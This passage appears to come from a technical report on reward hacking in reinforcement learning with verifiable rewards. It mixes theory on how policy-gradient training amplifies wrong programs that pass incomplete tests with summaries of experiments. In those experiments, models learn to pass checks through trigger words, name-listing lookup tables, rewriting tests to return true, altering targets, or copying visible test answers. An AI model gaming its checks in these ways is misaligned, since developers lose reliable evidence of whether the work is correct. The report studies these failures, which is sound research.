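With h = 0.01 and χ² = 4, the gap between pass rate and correctness is at most 0.01 + √0.0396 ≈ 0.21. A policy can reach this limit by making every accepted error about 21 times as likely and every other program about 0.8 times as likely. The bound becomes useless when χ² reaches (1 − h)/h, which is 99 here, because a policy at that distance can write only accepted errors.

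The chance that best-of-n returns an accepted error has a tighter limit of 1 − (1 − h)^n, the probability that at least one of the n programs is an accepted error. For h = 0.01 and n = 5, the limit is 4.9%, however the developer breaks ties.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve on a similar bound by Laidlaw and colleagues. Inserting the one-sided correlation into their theorem and simplifying gives, for base pass rate p and new pass rate p′,

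J_c ≥ p′(1 − q) − √( h(1 − q) × [χ² − (p′ − p)² / (p(1 − p))] ).

The term p′(1 − q) is the filter baseline. The square bracket is the part of the distance that the change in pass rate does not account for. It is 0 for a pure reweighting, which makes the bound exact. For the leap-year policy restricted to passing programs, the bound on correctness is 0.60, which is the true value, while the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees 0.47 and the simpler bound above 0.40. The advantage over the simpler bound shrinks when accepted errors are rare and the policy has also changed in ways that don't affect its pass rate. With p = 0.5, p′ = 0.9, h = 0.01 and χ² = 4, the bound from Liu and colleagues is 0.70 and the simpler one is 0.69.

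χ² over whole programs is often too large for any of these bounds to help. A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the choices at each position are independent, the per-token values of 1 + χ² multiply together. A χ² of 0.05 per token therefore gives 1.05^100 − 1 ≈ 130 for a program of 100 tokens. This exceeds the limit of 99 for h = 0.01, so small changes at each token can take a model's long programs from almost always honest to always wrong.

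## Why can training lower correctness when no correct program is penalised?

Policy-gradient training, the usual method in RLVR, pushes up the probability of each passing program in proportion to how often the policy already writes it. If the policy writes a wrong program that passes the tests more often than it writes a correct one, the wrong program becomes more likely relative to the correct one, even though both receive the same reward. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the correct program can become rarer without ever failing a test.

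### What one training step does

The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Language models do this for each token, but the effect is easier to see if each whole program has one score. Raising a program's score then makes it more probable and every other program less probable.

A program's advantage is its reward relative to the group of programs that the policy wrote with it. For each program in the group, the training algorithm takes the direction of score changes that makes that program more probable and multiplies it by the program's advantage. It then averages the results over the group to update the scores, as *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes. To find the direction for one written program, add 1 to that program's score, then subtract from every program's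 score that same program's current probability.

In the earlier group of 20 leap-year programs (six A, three B, one C and ten D), the advantages of +1 and −1 add up to zero, so the subtracted probabilities cancel. Each score changes by its number of copies divided by 20, upwards for the passing programs and downwards for D. With a learning rate of 1, one step has this effect:

| Program | Change in score | Old probability | New probability | Factor |
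|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.433 | 1.44 |
| B (wrong, passes) | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.186 | 1.24 |
| C (wrong, passes) | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 1.12 |
| D (wrong, fails) | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.324 | 0.65 |

A reweighting would have multiplied A, B and C by the same factor. Here the more common programs grow by a larger factor. Because the most common passing program is correct, correctness rises to 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the filter baseline at the same pass rate, and the accepted-error share q falls from 0.40 to 0.36. If A and B swapped their starting probabilities, q would rise from 0.70 to 0.72 and correctness would be 0.19, below the baseline's 0.20.

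One copy of a rare program moves the scores further than one copy of a common program. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the size of the move as proportional to √(1 − 2P + S), where P is the written program's probability and S is the chance that two programs drawn from the policy are the same. For the leap-year policy, S is 0.365, so a copy of C moves the scores about 1.3 times as far as a copy of A. But the policy writes A six times as often, so A's score rises more on average.

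Averaged over everything the policy might write, and without the division by the standard deviation, the score of program y rises at the rate

π(y) × (R(y) − p).

The second factor is the same for every passing program, but the first, π(y), is not. If the algorithm divided each push by π(y), all passing scores would rise equally, which would give the reweighting behind the filter baseline. The algorithm does not do this, and it samples the next group from the updated policy, so a program that gains probability in one step receives a larger push in the next.

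### One correct program against one accepted error

The smallest case has one program each of types G, H and N, with independent scores θ_G, θ_H and θ_N. It is convenient to treat training as gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and follow the exact average. The scores then change at these rates:

- θ_G rises at p_G(1 − p)
- θ_H rises at p_H(1 − p)
- θ_N falls at p(1 − p)

The log-odds of H against G, ln(p_H / p_G), equal θ_H − θ_G. Moya and colleagues derive that, in this example, the log-odds change at the rate (p_H − p_G)(1 − p), so the odds increasingly favour whichever passing program starts out more probable. If the two start out equally probable, they stay that way.

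Two quantities stay constant during training, so the outcome can be found without simulating the steps. The first is the sum of the three scores, because their rates of change add up to zero. The second is the difference exp(−θ_G) − exp(−θ_H), because both terms change at the same rate. The rate for exp(−θ_G) is −exp(−θ_G) × p_G(1 − p), which simplifies to −(1 − p)/Z because p_G is exp(θ_G) divided by Z, the sum of the three exponentials. The calculation for exp(−θ_H) is the same and also gives −(1 − p)/Z.

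Suppose the policy starts with G at 0.1, H at 0.5 and N at 0.4. We can take the logarithms of these probabilities as the starting scores, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Write g, h and n for the exponentials of the three scores. Throughout training,

1/g − 1/h = 10 − 2 = 8 and g × h × n = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02.

When the pass rate reaches 0.99, g + h = 99n. The three equations then give g ≈ 0.121, h ≈ 3.98 and n ≈ 0.041. Dividing by their sum, 4.14, gives p_G ≈ 0.03 and p_H ≈ 0.96. The policy started with p_G = 0.5 and p_H = 0.1, so H has become far more likely than G. The same method gives the probabilities at intermediate pass rates.

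| Pass rate | Correctness from G 0.1, H 0.5 | Filter baseline | Correctness from G 0.5, H 0.1 | Filter baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.095 | 0.133 | 0.705 | 0.667 |
| 0.90 | 0.077 | 0.150 | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| 0.99 | 0.029 | 0.165 | 0.961 | 0.825 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.989 | 0.833 |

The pass rate follows the same curve in both runs, because its rate of change does not depend on which passing program is correct. But by the end, one run almost always produces the correct program, while the other almost always produces an incorrect one.

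Training never lowers the correct program's score in either run. In the run where correctness falls, θ_G rises from −2.30 to −2.11 by the time the pass rate reaches 0.99, while θ_H rises from −0.69 to 1.38. G loses probability because θ_H rises faster. If training continues, g approaches 1/8 while h grows without limit, so correctness tends to 0. A KL penalty would stop this, since the penalised optimum keeps the starting proportions of G and H.

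### When a rising pass rate comes with falling correctness

Correctness equals p(1 − q), so it changes for two reasons. A higher pass rate raises it at the rate (1 − q) × ṗ, where the dot means the rate of change, and a growing share of accepted errors lowers it at the rate p × q̇. Correctness therefore falls whenever

p × q̇ > (1 − q) × ṗ.

Proposition 3.1 of Moya and colleagues connects this inequality to the formal definition of reward hacking. It states that, under gradient flow on the pass rate, some later policy has a higher pass rate but lower correctness than an earlier one exactly when the inequality holds at some moment during training.

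The proof in one direction starts from a moment when correctness is falling. The parameters must then be moving, and gradient flow moves them only in a direction that raises the pass rate. Correctness therefore keeps falling and the pass rate keeps rising for some short interval, and the policies at its start and end are the two policies. In the other direction, if correctness is lower at a later time than at an earlier one, then by the mean value theorem it was falling at some moment in between.

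A rising q does not by itself lower correctness. In the run that starts with G at 0.1 and H at 0.5, q rises from 0.833 to 0.847 as the pass rate goes from 0.60 to 0.66, and correctness rises too, from 0.100 to 0.101, because both passing programs gain probability from N. After that point the inequality holds and correctness declines. Whether a developer who stops training early sees a drop in correctness depends on when they stop.

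Proposition 3.2 explains what makes q grow when programs do not have independent scores. For each group S, let d_S be the gradient of ln p_S, which is the direction in the model's parameters that raises the group's log-probability fastest. The log-odds of accepted errors against correct programs then change at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(d_H − d_G) · (d_G − d_N) + q × |d_H − d_G|²].

The dot denotes the inner product, which is positive when two directions point broadly the same way. The accepted-error share grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive.

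Moya and colleagues call the term with q the hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the passing programs, so this term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with q. They call the other term the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the change that favours correct programs over failing ones also favours accepted errors over correct programs, and negative if that change favours correct programs over accepted errors. Negative leakage opposes the hack bias and can outweigh it.

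In the smallest case, the parameters are the three scores. The direction d_H − d_G has entries +1 for θ_H and −1 for θ_G, and d_G − d_N has entries +1 for θ_G and −1 for θ_N. Their inner product is −1, and the squared length of d_H − d_G is 2. The bracket is therefore 2q − 1, so accepted errors gain exactly when q is above 1/2.

That threshold holds only when there is one correct program. Suppose instead that there is one accepted error and k correct programs, each with its own score, and that the policy writes the correct programs equally often. The leakage becomes −1/k and the squared length 1 + 1/k, so the threshold falls to q = 1/(k + 1). For example, suppose ten correct programs each have probability 0.05 and the accepted error has 0.10. Correct programs are five times as common in total, but q = 1/6 is above the threshold of 1/11. When the pass rate reaches 0.99, q has risen to 0.24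 and correctness is 0.76, below the filter baseline's 0.825. The accepted error eventually takes over because it is the most common single program.

A model that writes one solution with many different variable names would be in this position if it learned each version separately. Neural networks don't learn this way, because similar programs depend on largely the same parameters.

### Programs that resemble each other

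Moya and colleagues tested their account on a contextual bandit, a task in which the policy sees a prompt, gives one response and receives a reward. The task had eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 failing responses. Every response had four numerical features, and its score was a weighted sum of them plus a fixed offset that set its starting probability. Training changed only the four weights, so raising one response's score also raised the scores of responses with similar features.

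Accepted errors averaged (1, 1) on the first two features, correct responses (1, −1) and failing responses (0, −0.5). The first feature separated passing responses from failing ones, and the second separated accepted errors from correct responses. These averages give an initial leakage of −1 and a hack bias of 4q, so accepted errors gain if q is above 1/4. All runs started at a pass rate of 2/3.

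| Starting q | Leakage plus hack bias at the start | What happened to correctness as the pass rate rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | it rose |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | it rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | it fell throughout the recorded interval |

With one program of each type and independent scores, the policy that started at 0.3 would have improved. In the bandit it got worse because the failing responses resembled the correct ones more than they resembled the accepted errors. Training the policy away from failing responses therefore also moved it away from correct ones.

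A follow-up experiment kept q at 0.3 and changed only the failing responses. When their average on the second feature was −1.5, even further from the accepted errors, correctness rose briefly and then declined. When the average was 0.5, on the same side as the accepted errors, correctness rose throughout. The failing responses therefore determined whether training helped, even though they received no reward. Something similar could happen with code. If most failing programs are buggy attempts at the general rule, making them less probable may also discourage correct versions of the rule without discouraging lookup tables.

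In the −1.5 setting the threshold for q is negative, so accepted errors gain however rare they are, but rare errors take time to matter. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a limit for a single prompt and scores that are weighted sums of features. If two rewards differ only on certain outputs, as R and c do on accepted errors, and those outputs are rare enough in the starting policy, training on either reward gives nearly the same policy up to any chosen time. The starting probability this allows shrinks exponentially as that time grows. With features of length 1, keeping the two policies within 0.01 of each other for one unit of time requires a starting p_H below about one in a million. The theorem supports the intuition about rare errors but is of little use for a long training run.

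Moya and colleagues built the bandit to show the mechanism, choosing its features by hand and using exact gradients. Finite steps changed the results by only about 0.01 at the largest learning rate they tried, but they caution that sampling noise, KL penalties and optimisers such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each parameter, can all change the dynamics.

### Wrong answers that pass on many prompts

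A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes what the model writes on others. Li and colleagues studied how this affects a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on some prompts and rejects on others. They call the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts it the answer's universality, u.

Suppose, in the simplest version, that the model writes the same wrong answer equally often on every prompt and that every prompt has the same pass rate V. The answer's advantage is 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. If the model's parameters carry each push over to all the other prompts, the average push is

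u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

A wrong answer that passes on a fraction u of prompts gains if u is above the overall pass rate and loses if it is below. With u = 0.25, the push is +0.15 at a pass rate of 0.10 but −0.25 at a pass rate of 0.50, so the same answer can spread early in training and decline later. A wrong answer that passes on every prompt is never pushed down in this way. In code, a program that stops the test run early and reports success might pass on nearly every prompt, whereas the function that accepts every year divisible by 4 passes only on the leap-year prompt.

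The general formula of Li and colleagues weights each prompt by how often the model writes the wrong answer to it and by how strongly updates carry over between prompts, but it covers only one of the ways prompts affect each other. When they compared it with the exact cross-prompt effect in their model, the signs agreed on 70% of the prompts they probed. The simplified formula based on u alone agreed on 53%, about chance level. The general formula is better at explaining the direction of an effect than at predicting its size.

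Their experiment used the same 64 multiplications as their check of the filter baseline, with two-digit strings as answers. The policy was a small transformer with 101,706 parameters. A supervised stage first taught it to give the right answer 44% of the time and also trained it on the wrong answers that the verifier would accept. On each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong string, so the number of accepted errors was the same in every condition. The conditions differed in how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from all 64 sharing one to each having its own, with several levels in between.

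Li and colleagues measured the hack fraction, which is the accepted-error share on each prompt averaged over the prompts. The filter baseline predicts that it stays at its starting value, about 0.128. After 400 training steps, with results averaged over ten runs, they found:

| Wrong string | Hack fraction | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| different on every prompt (u = 1/64) | 0.025 | 0.974 |
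| the same on every prompt (u = 1) | 0.160 | 0.840 |

Training removed most of the accepted errors that worked on only one prompt. The rise to 0.160 for the shared string is less certain, because the ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, below the starting value. It is much clearer that the two conditions differ than that training increased hacking with the shared string. Correctness rose in both conditions.

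A control experiment tested whether the shared parameters caused the difference by giving every prompt its own copy of the transformer, with all copies starting from the same weights. The effect of universality disappeared. For each doubling of the number of prompts that shared a wrong string, the change in hack fraction grew by 0.0210 with one shared model but by only 0.0019 with separate copies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the string that passed everywhere, the separate copies reached a correctness of 0.959.

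A second control varied only the verifier. The researchers trained one starting model to write the same wrong string about equally often on every prompt, then changed the prompts on which the verifier accepted it. The shared model suppressed the string more than separate parameters did whenever the verifier rejected it on any prompts, even when it accepted the string on half of them. This fits the simple formula, since u − V is negative for every u below 1 once the pass rate is close to 1. In the main experiment, by contrast, the starting model wrote each wrong string mostly on prompts where the verifier accepted it, so the prompts where it was rejected had little effect.

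### The effect of the learning rate and the optimiser

Li and colleagues chose the smallest learning rate whose final pass rate was within 0.001 of the best, as a developer without correct answers would. Other learning rates gave very different results. The table shows how much the hack fraction changed from the starting model when they trained the shared model with Adam.

| Learning rate | Different string on every prompt | Same string on every prompt |
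|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

Correctness was always higher when one string passed on every prompt than when each prompt had its own passing string, but the learning rate determined whether either case improved on the starting model. With the shared string, the pass rate reached at least 0.997 at each of the three smallest learning rates, even though most of the passing answers were wrong at the third, so the pass rate was almost useless for detecting this. With different strings, correctness at a learning rate of 0.01 was only 0.275, lower than before training.

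The pattern also held for other training methods. With sampled groups of eight and the group-relative advantage, the hack fraction fell by 0.103 with different strings and rose by 0.663 with the shared one. The most extreme result came from plain gradient steps without Adam. With the shared string, the hack fraction reached 1.000 and correctness fell from 0.441 to 0, while with different strings correctness rose to 0.926.

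Even when each prompt has its own parameters, the optimiser affects the result. Plain gradient steps had lowered the hack fraction by 0.077 when the pass rate reached 0.84, as the smallest case predicts if correct answers usually start ahead. Adam had raised it by 0.021 when the pass rate reached 0.87. Li and colleagues note that under Adam a wrong answer that starts behind the correct one can overtake it, which gradient flow does not allow. The rule that the leading program wins therefore depends on the training method and does not follow from the reward alone.

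A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the filter baseline. With a different string on every prompt, a penalty of strength 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting value and cut correctness from 0.978 to 0.821, removing an improvement that training would otherwise have made. The penalty helps if the starting model's mix of correct and wrong passing answers is better than the mix training would reach, and hurts if it is worse. Repairs to the verifier also vary in value, since removing a wrong answer that passes on every prompt can help more than removing the same number of scattered ones.

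### Partial credit can stall learning

If developers reward the fraction of tests passed, training can stall on a wrong program that passes only some of the tests, even though the correct program has the highest reward.

Suppose the policy writes the correct leap-year program A with probability 0.05, program D, which passes two of the three tests, with probability 0.85, and a program that crashes with probability 0.10. With partial credit, their rewards are 1, 2/3 and 0, and the average reward is about 0.617. Each program's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times (its reward minus the average reward).

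| Program | Rate with partial credit | Rate with all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.05 × 0.383 ≈ +0.019 | 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ +0.048 |
| D (passes two of three tests) | 0.85 × 0.050 ≈ +0.043 | 0.85 × (−0.05) ≈ −0.043 |
| crashes | 0.10 × (−0.617) ≈ −0.062 | 0.10 × (−0.05) = −0.005 |

With partial credit, D's score rises more than twice as fast as A's, and A's probability falls. With the all-or-nothing reward, A's probability rises from the first step. Reweighting with partial credit could not have lowered correctness here.

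Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Their theorem assumes that each output has an independent score, one output has the highest reward, one has a middling reward above the starting policy's average, and all the rest have rewards below that average. They compare training on these rewards with training on the same rewards, except that the middling output gets the lowest possible value. As the starting probability of the best output shrinks, the extra time needed with the middling reward grows without limit.

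The policy first concentrates on the middling output, and the best output becomes rarer. The average reward is then almost equal to the middling output's reward, so the middling output's score barely changes. The best output's score also barely changes, because the policy almost never produces it. In simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy stagnated in this way, but it moved directly to the best output when the middling output also received −1. The result in the theorem's title follows from the same comparison, because underrating a middling output can speed up learning. For a test suite, the harmful case is a wrong program that receives a middling reward and is more common than the correct program at the start.

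In a stall of this kind, the best output keeps a positive advantage over the middling one, so with independent scores the policy can still escape, however slowly. But once an accepted error in H dominates, nothing in the reward favours a correct program over it, because both get the same reward. Shang and colleagues also show that if the features of the best and the middling output point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best one, and that if they point in similar directions, the attraction to the middling output need not hinder this.

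They also tested the idea on a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt came with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and a response was correct only if it met both. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

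However, all-or-nothing rewards are not always better. In some of the additional experiments, the model quickly learned both constraints with partial credit but failed to learn them with the all-or-nothing reward. If a policy almost never writes a fully correct program, an all-or-nothing reward gives training almost nothing to reinforce. Shang and colleagues cite work in which starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards did better in this situation than using all-or-nothing rewards from the start.

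## What happened when models were trained on incomplete checks?

When researchers trained small code models on tests with ordinary gaps, the models wrote wrong programs that passed about as often at the end of training as at the start, and any loss of correctness was too small to detect. In other experiments, where one wrong behaviour could pass the check on every prompt, training often made that behaviour dominant and sometimes left almost no correct answers. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and several did not involve code. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

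### Random and systematic errors

Some of the disagreement comes from the kind of error that researchers put into the check. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. For example, a check might accept every wrong response with the same fixed probability. A systematic error depends on the prompt and the response, so the same wrong response can pass every time.

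An incomplete test suite makes systematic errors. On every run, the leap-year suite accepts program B, which treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and rejects D. Tests that fail by accident add random errors, but these are rejections of correct programs.

Two checks with the same error rate can therefore train a model differently. Under the leap-year policy, wrong programs have a total probability of 0.70 and the suite accepts 0.20 of that, or two in seven. Compare it with a check that accepts every correct program and accepts any wrong program two times in seven, at random. Both checks have a pass rate of 0.50 and a p_H of 0.20. As before, a program's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times (its reward minus the pass rate), so the average rates are:

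| Program | Reward from the suite | Rate of change | Average reward from the random check | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | +0.150 | 1 | +0.150 |
| B (wrong) | 1 | +0.075 | 0.286 | −0.032 |
| C (wrong) | 1 | +0.025 | 0.286 | −0.011 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −0.250 | 0.286 | −0.107 |

Both checks raise the probability of A equally, but the suite also raises the probability of B, while the random check lowers it. Always producing A is the only policy that earns the highest average reward under the random check, but always producing B earns just as much under the suite.

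More generally, suppose a check accepts a fraction a of wrong programs and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, both at random. Correct programs then receive an average reward of 1 − b and wrong programs an average of a, so correct programs are rewarded more when 1 − a − b is positive. This quantity is Youden's index, J, the share of correct programs that the check accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. Egashira and colleagues summarise a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026), which found that training with random errors can still reach perfect performance when J is positive, but collapses when J is negative. Experiments with random errors have also been mostly reassuring. Li and colleagues cite a study in which random error rates of up to 20% left the reward within one point of that from training on a clean check.

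The condition J > 0 is equivalent to the earlier condition for reweighting to raise correctness, p_G·p_N > p_H·p_F. A suite of valid tests accepts every correct program, so its J is 1 minus the share of wrong programs it accepts and is never negative. A theory of random errors would therefore predict no lasting harm from any valid suite that rejects at least some of the wrong programs the policy writes. Whether this holds for systematic errors has to be tested experimentally.

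### Ordinary gaps in code tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared the same training on flawed and improved tests, which Rajan's audit had identified as the natural next step. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Its extension, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a code model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 problems for 400 steps, using Group Relative Policy Optimization without a KL penalty. Five runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and five rewarded them for passing the extra tests instead, with everything else the same.

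Before the runs, Zhang registered a rule that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as negligible. On 292 problems outside the training set, scored with extra tests, the models trained on the extra tests were 0.20 points ahead of those trained on the original tests, and the upper confidence limit on the difference was 0.75 points. Both groups improved on their starting point. During training, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the extra tests did, so their pass rate overstated success, but this did little measurable damage to performance on new problems.

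The accepted errors did not spread during training either. Among programs that passed the original tests, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Some of these programs were correct, because the extra tests also contain mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that failed, using written rules that a human adjudicator had signed, and confirmed 47.57% as wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Under earlier versions of the rules, the figure was 68.84% and then 59.91%, and each revision excused more programs. About half of 15% suggests an accepted-error share q of roughly 7%, but this is only a guide because the 47.57% and 15% figures weight the programs differently.

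An audit by Zhang supports the view that the models already made these errors before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded what fraction of the passing ones failed the extra tests. This fraction predicted where training would reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 problems. On the 77 training problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

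Second, the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang took 11 cases in which a particular wrong output kept earning reward during training and sampled new programs from the untrained models. In 9 of the 11 cases, among the new programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, the wrong output was at least as common as in the trained models. Third, in the largest of these cases all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model was not just repeating one program that passed. A search for signs of deliberate test evasion found none.

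Training could have favoured wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so only those programs were reinforced. Even so, the share of such programs did not grow. Two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results. The audit's correlations were 0.81 and 0.70, respectively, and the confirmed wrong shares were 45% and 63%. Runs of 800 steps with both models also showed no growth, although the Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time.

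The experiment's main weakness is that training changed the models so little. The first model gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems. In the smallest worked case, with one correct program and one wrong program that the tests accept, correctness fell clearly only after the pass rate had risen a long way. A run that barely changes the policy would therefore look much the same whether errors are inherited or slowly amplified.

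The average could also hide damage on particular problems. On the 47 held-out problems where the audit had found accepted errors, the models trained on the original tests were 1.60 points behind, but five problems accounted for 60% of that gap. With deepseek-coder, training on the original tests instead gave a 1.39-point lead. Zhang treats this result as exploratory and draws no causal conclusion from it.

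### Wrong behaviour that passes on every prompt

Egashira and colleagues built checks whose systematic errors a model could learn to exploit. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so the correct answer was always known. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a method closely related to Group Relative Policy Optimization. Some checks accepted wrong answers at random. Others accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, or any response containing a chosen word. The table shows the percentage of correct responses on 500 new questions.

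| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
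| rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |

The "python" check accepts every correct answer and errs only by accepting wrong ones, yet training on it reduced correctness from about one answer in five to almost none. The models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. With the "Certainly" check, they put that word in front of ordinary reasoning that was often right, and correctness stopped improving but did not collapse. Once nearly every response earns the reward, the models have little left to learn from it.

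Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain the trigger and average the advantages that an exact check would have given them. A positive value means that these responses are correct more often than average. They then trained OLMo3-7B many times, with a different three-word phrase as the trigger each time. Four of the runs show the pattern:

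| Trigger phrase | Share of responses with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers led to collapse, but a rarer one did almost no harm because training on the correct answers removed it before the model could exploit it. Phrases associated with correct answers spread and led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. This agrees with the earlier analysis of gradient training, in which the starting frequency of accepted errors and their resemblance to correct responses determined the outcome.

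A check's initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would end. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers, so that only errors on one side of the right answer passed, the check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so it could not exploit a check that accepted responses containing that word, and the check had the same effect as an exact one. When the check accepted "python" responses only half the time, the base models no longer exploited it.

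The trigger words are artificial, but Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found similar behaviour with a check that a developer might plausibly write. In their task, the model gets descriptions of some trains, labelled by whether they travel east, and must find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The weaker check only tests whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which is a lookup table like program C. The stronger check renames the trains and cars before it applies the rule, so a list of names fails while a rule about red cars still works.

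Helff and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps with each check. When they trained with the weaker check, the rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250. The reward from the weaker check then kept rising while the reward from the stronger one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. Egashira and colleagues' term for this is a plateau, since the model stopped improving at real rule-finding but did not get worse. When the stronger check was used in training, the gap stayed near zero. There was one run with each check, so there is little evidence of how much the timing or size of the gap would vary.

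### When the training data already contains cheating

Unlike Zhang's models, which started with ordinary bugs, the models in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) had seen a few examples of cheating before reinforcement learning began. The task gives the model some numbers and a target, and asks for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The model receives two files, one for its solution and one with the test, and can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test to return true. The true reward, which checks the expression against the original problem, was not used in training.

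Wrong answers pass in this experiment because the model can write to the files, not because tests are missing. The test checks both the expression's value and the numbers it uses, so a developer could close the loophole by making the files read-only. The experiment is still informative about one-sided error, because a correct expression always passes if the files are untouched.

Eight models went through reinforcement learning directly, and only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned other models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They followed the common practice of keeping only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were cheats. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still almost never cheated, but during reinforcement learning their cheating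 rates rose to 80% or 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of its responses. Llama3.1-8B went through the same fine-tuning, but its cheating rate stayed near zero.

Filtering alone could increase cheating on problems that a model never solves, but it cannot explain why some models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments abandoned correct solutions when cheating spread.

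In a control run, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, which shows that the behaviour came from the cheats in the fine-tuning data. The rate of cheating also varied with the proportion of cheats in that data. With 2,000 fine-tuning examples in every case, Qwen2.5-3B cheated at a rate of about 0.19 when 5% of the examples were cheats, and at about 0.45 to 0.52 when 10% or 20% were.

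The starting data also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose starting data included the cheats, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The inheritance and amplification accounts are compatible, because a model can inherit a rare behaviour from its data and then exhibit it nearly all the time after training.

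Khalifa and colleagues next tested the trained models on HumanEval, giving them at most three tests for each problem and hiding the rest. A language model judged whether programs that passed the visible tests had copied their answers or returned a fixed value. The share of such programs rose from 0.04 before any training to 0.41 after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 0.03 to 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the increase is large. The models had learned to override the test on the number puzzles but copied answers from it on HumanEval, so training on one flawed check had apparently made them more likely to exploit a different one.

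### Which direction of error costs more?

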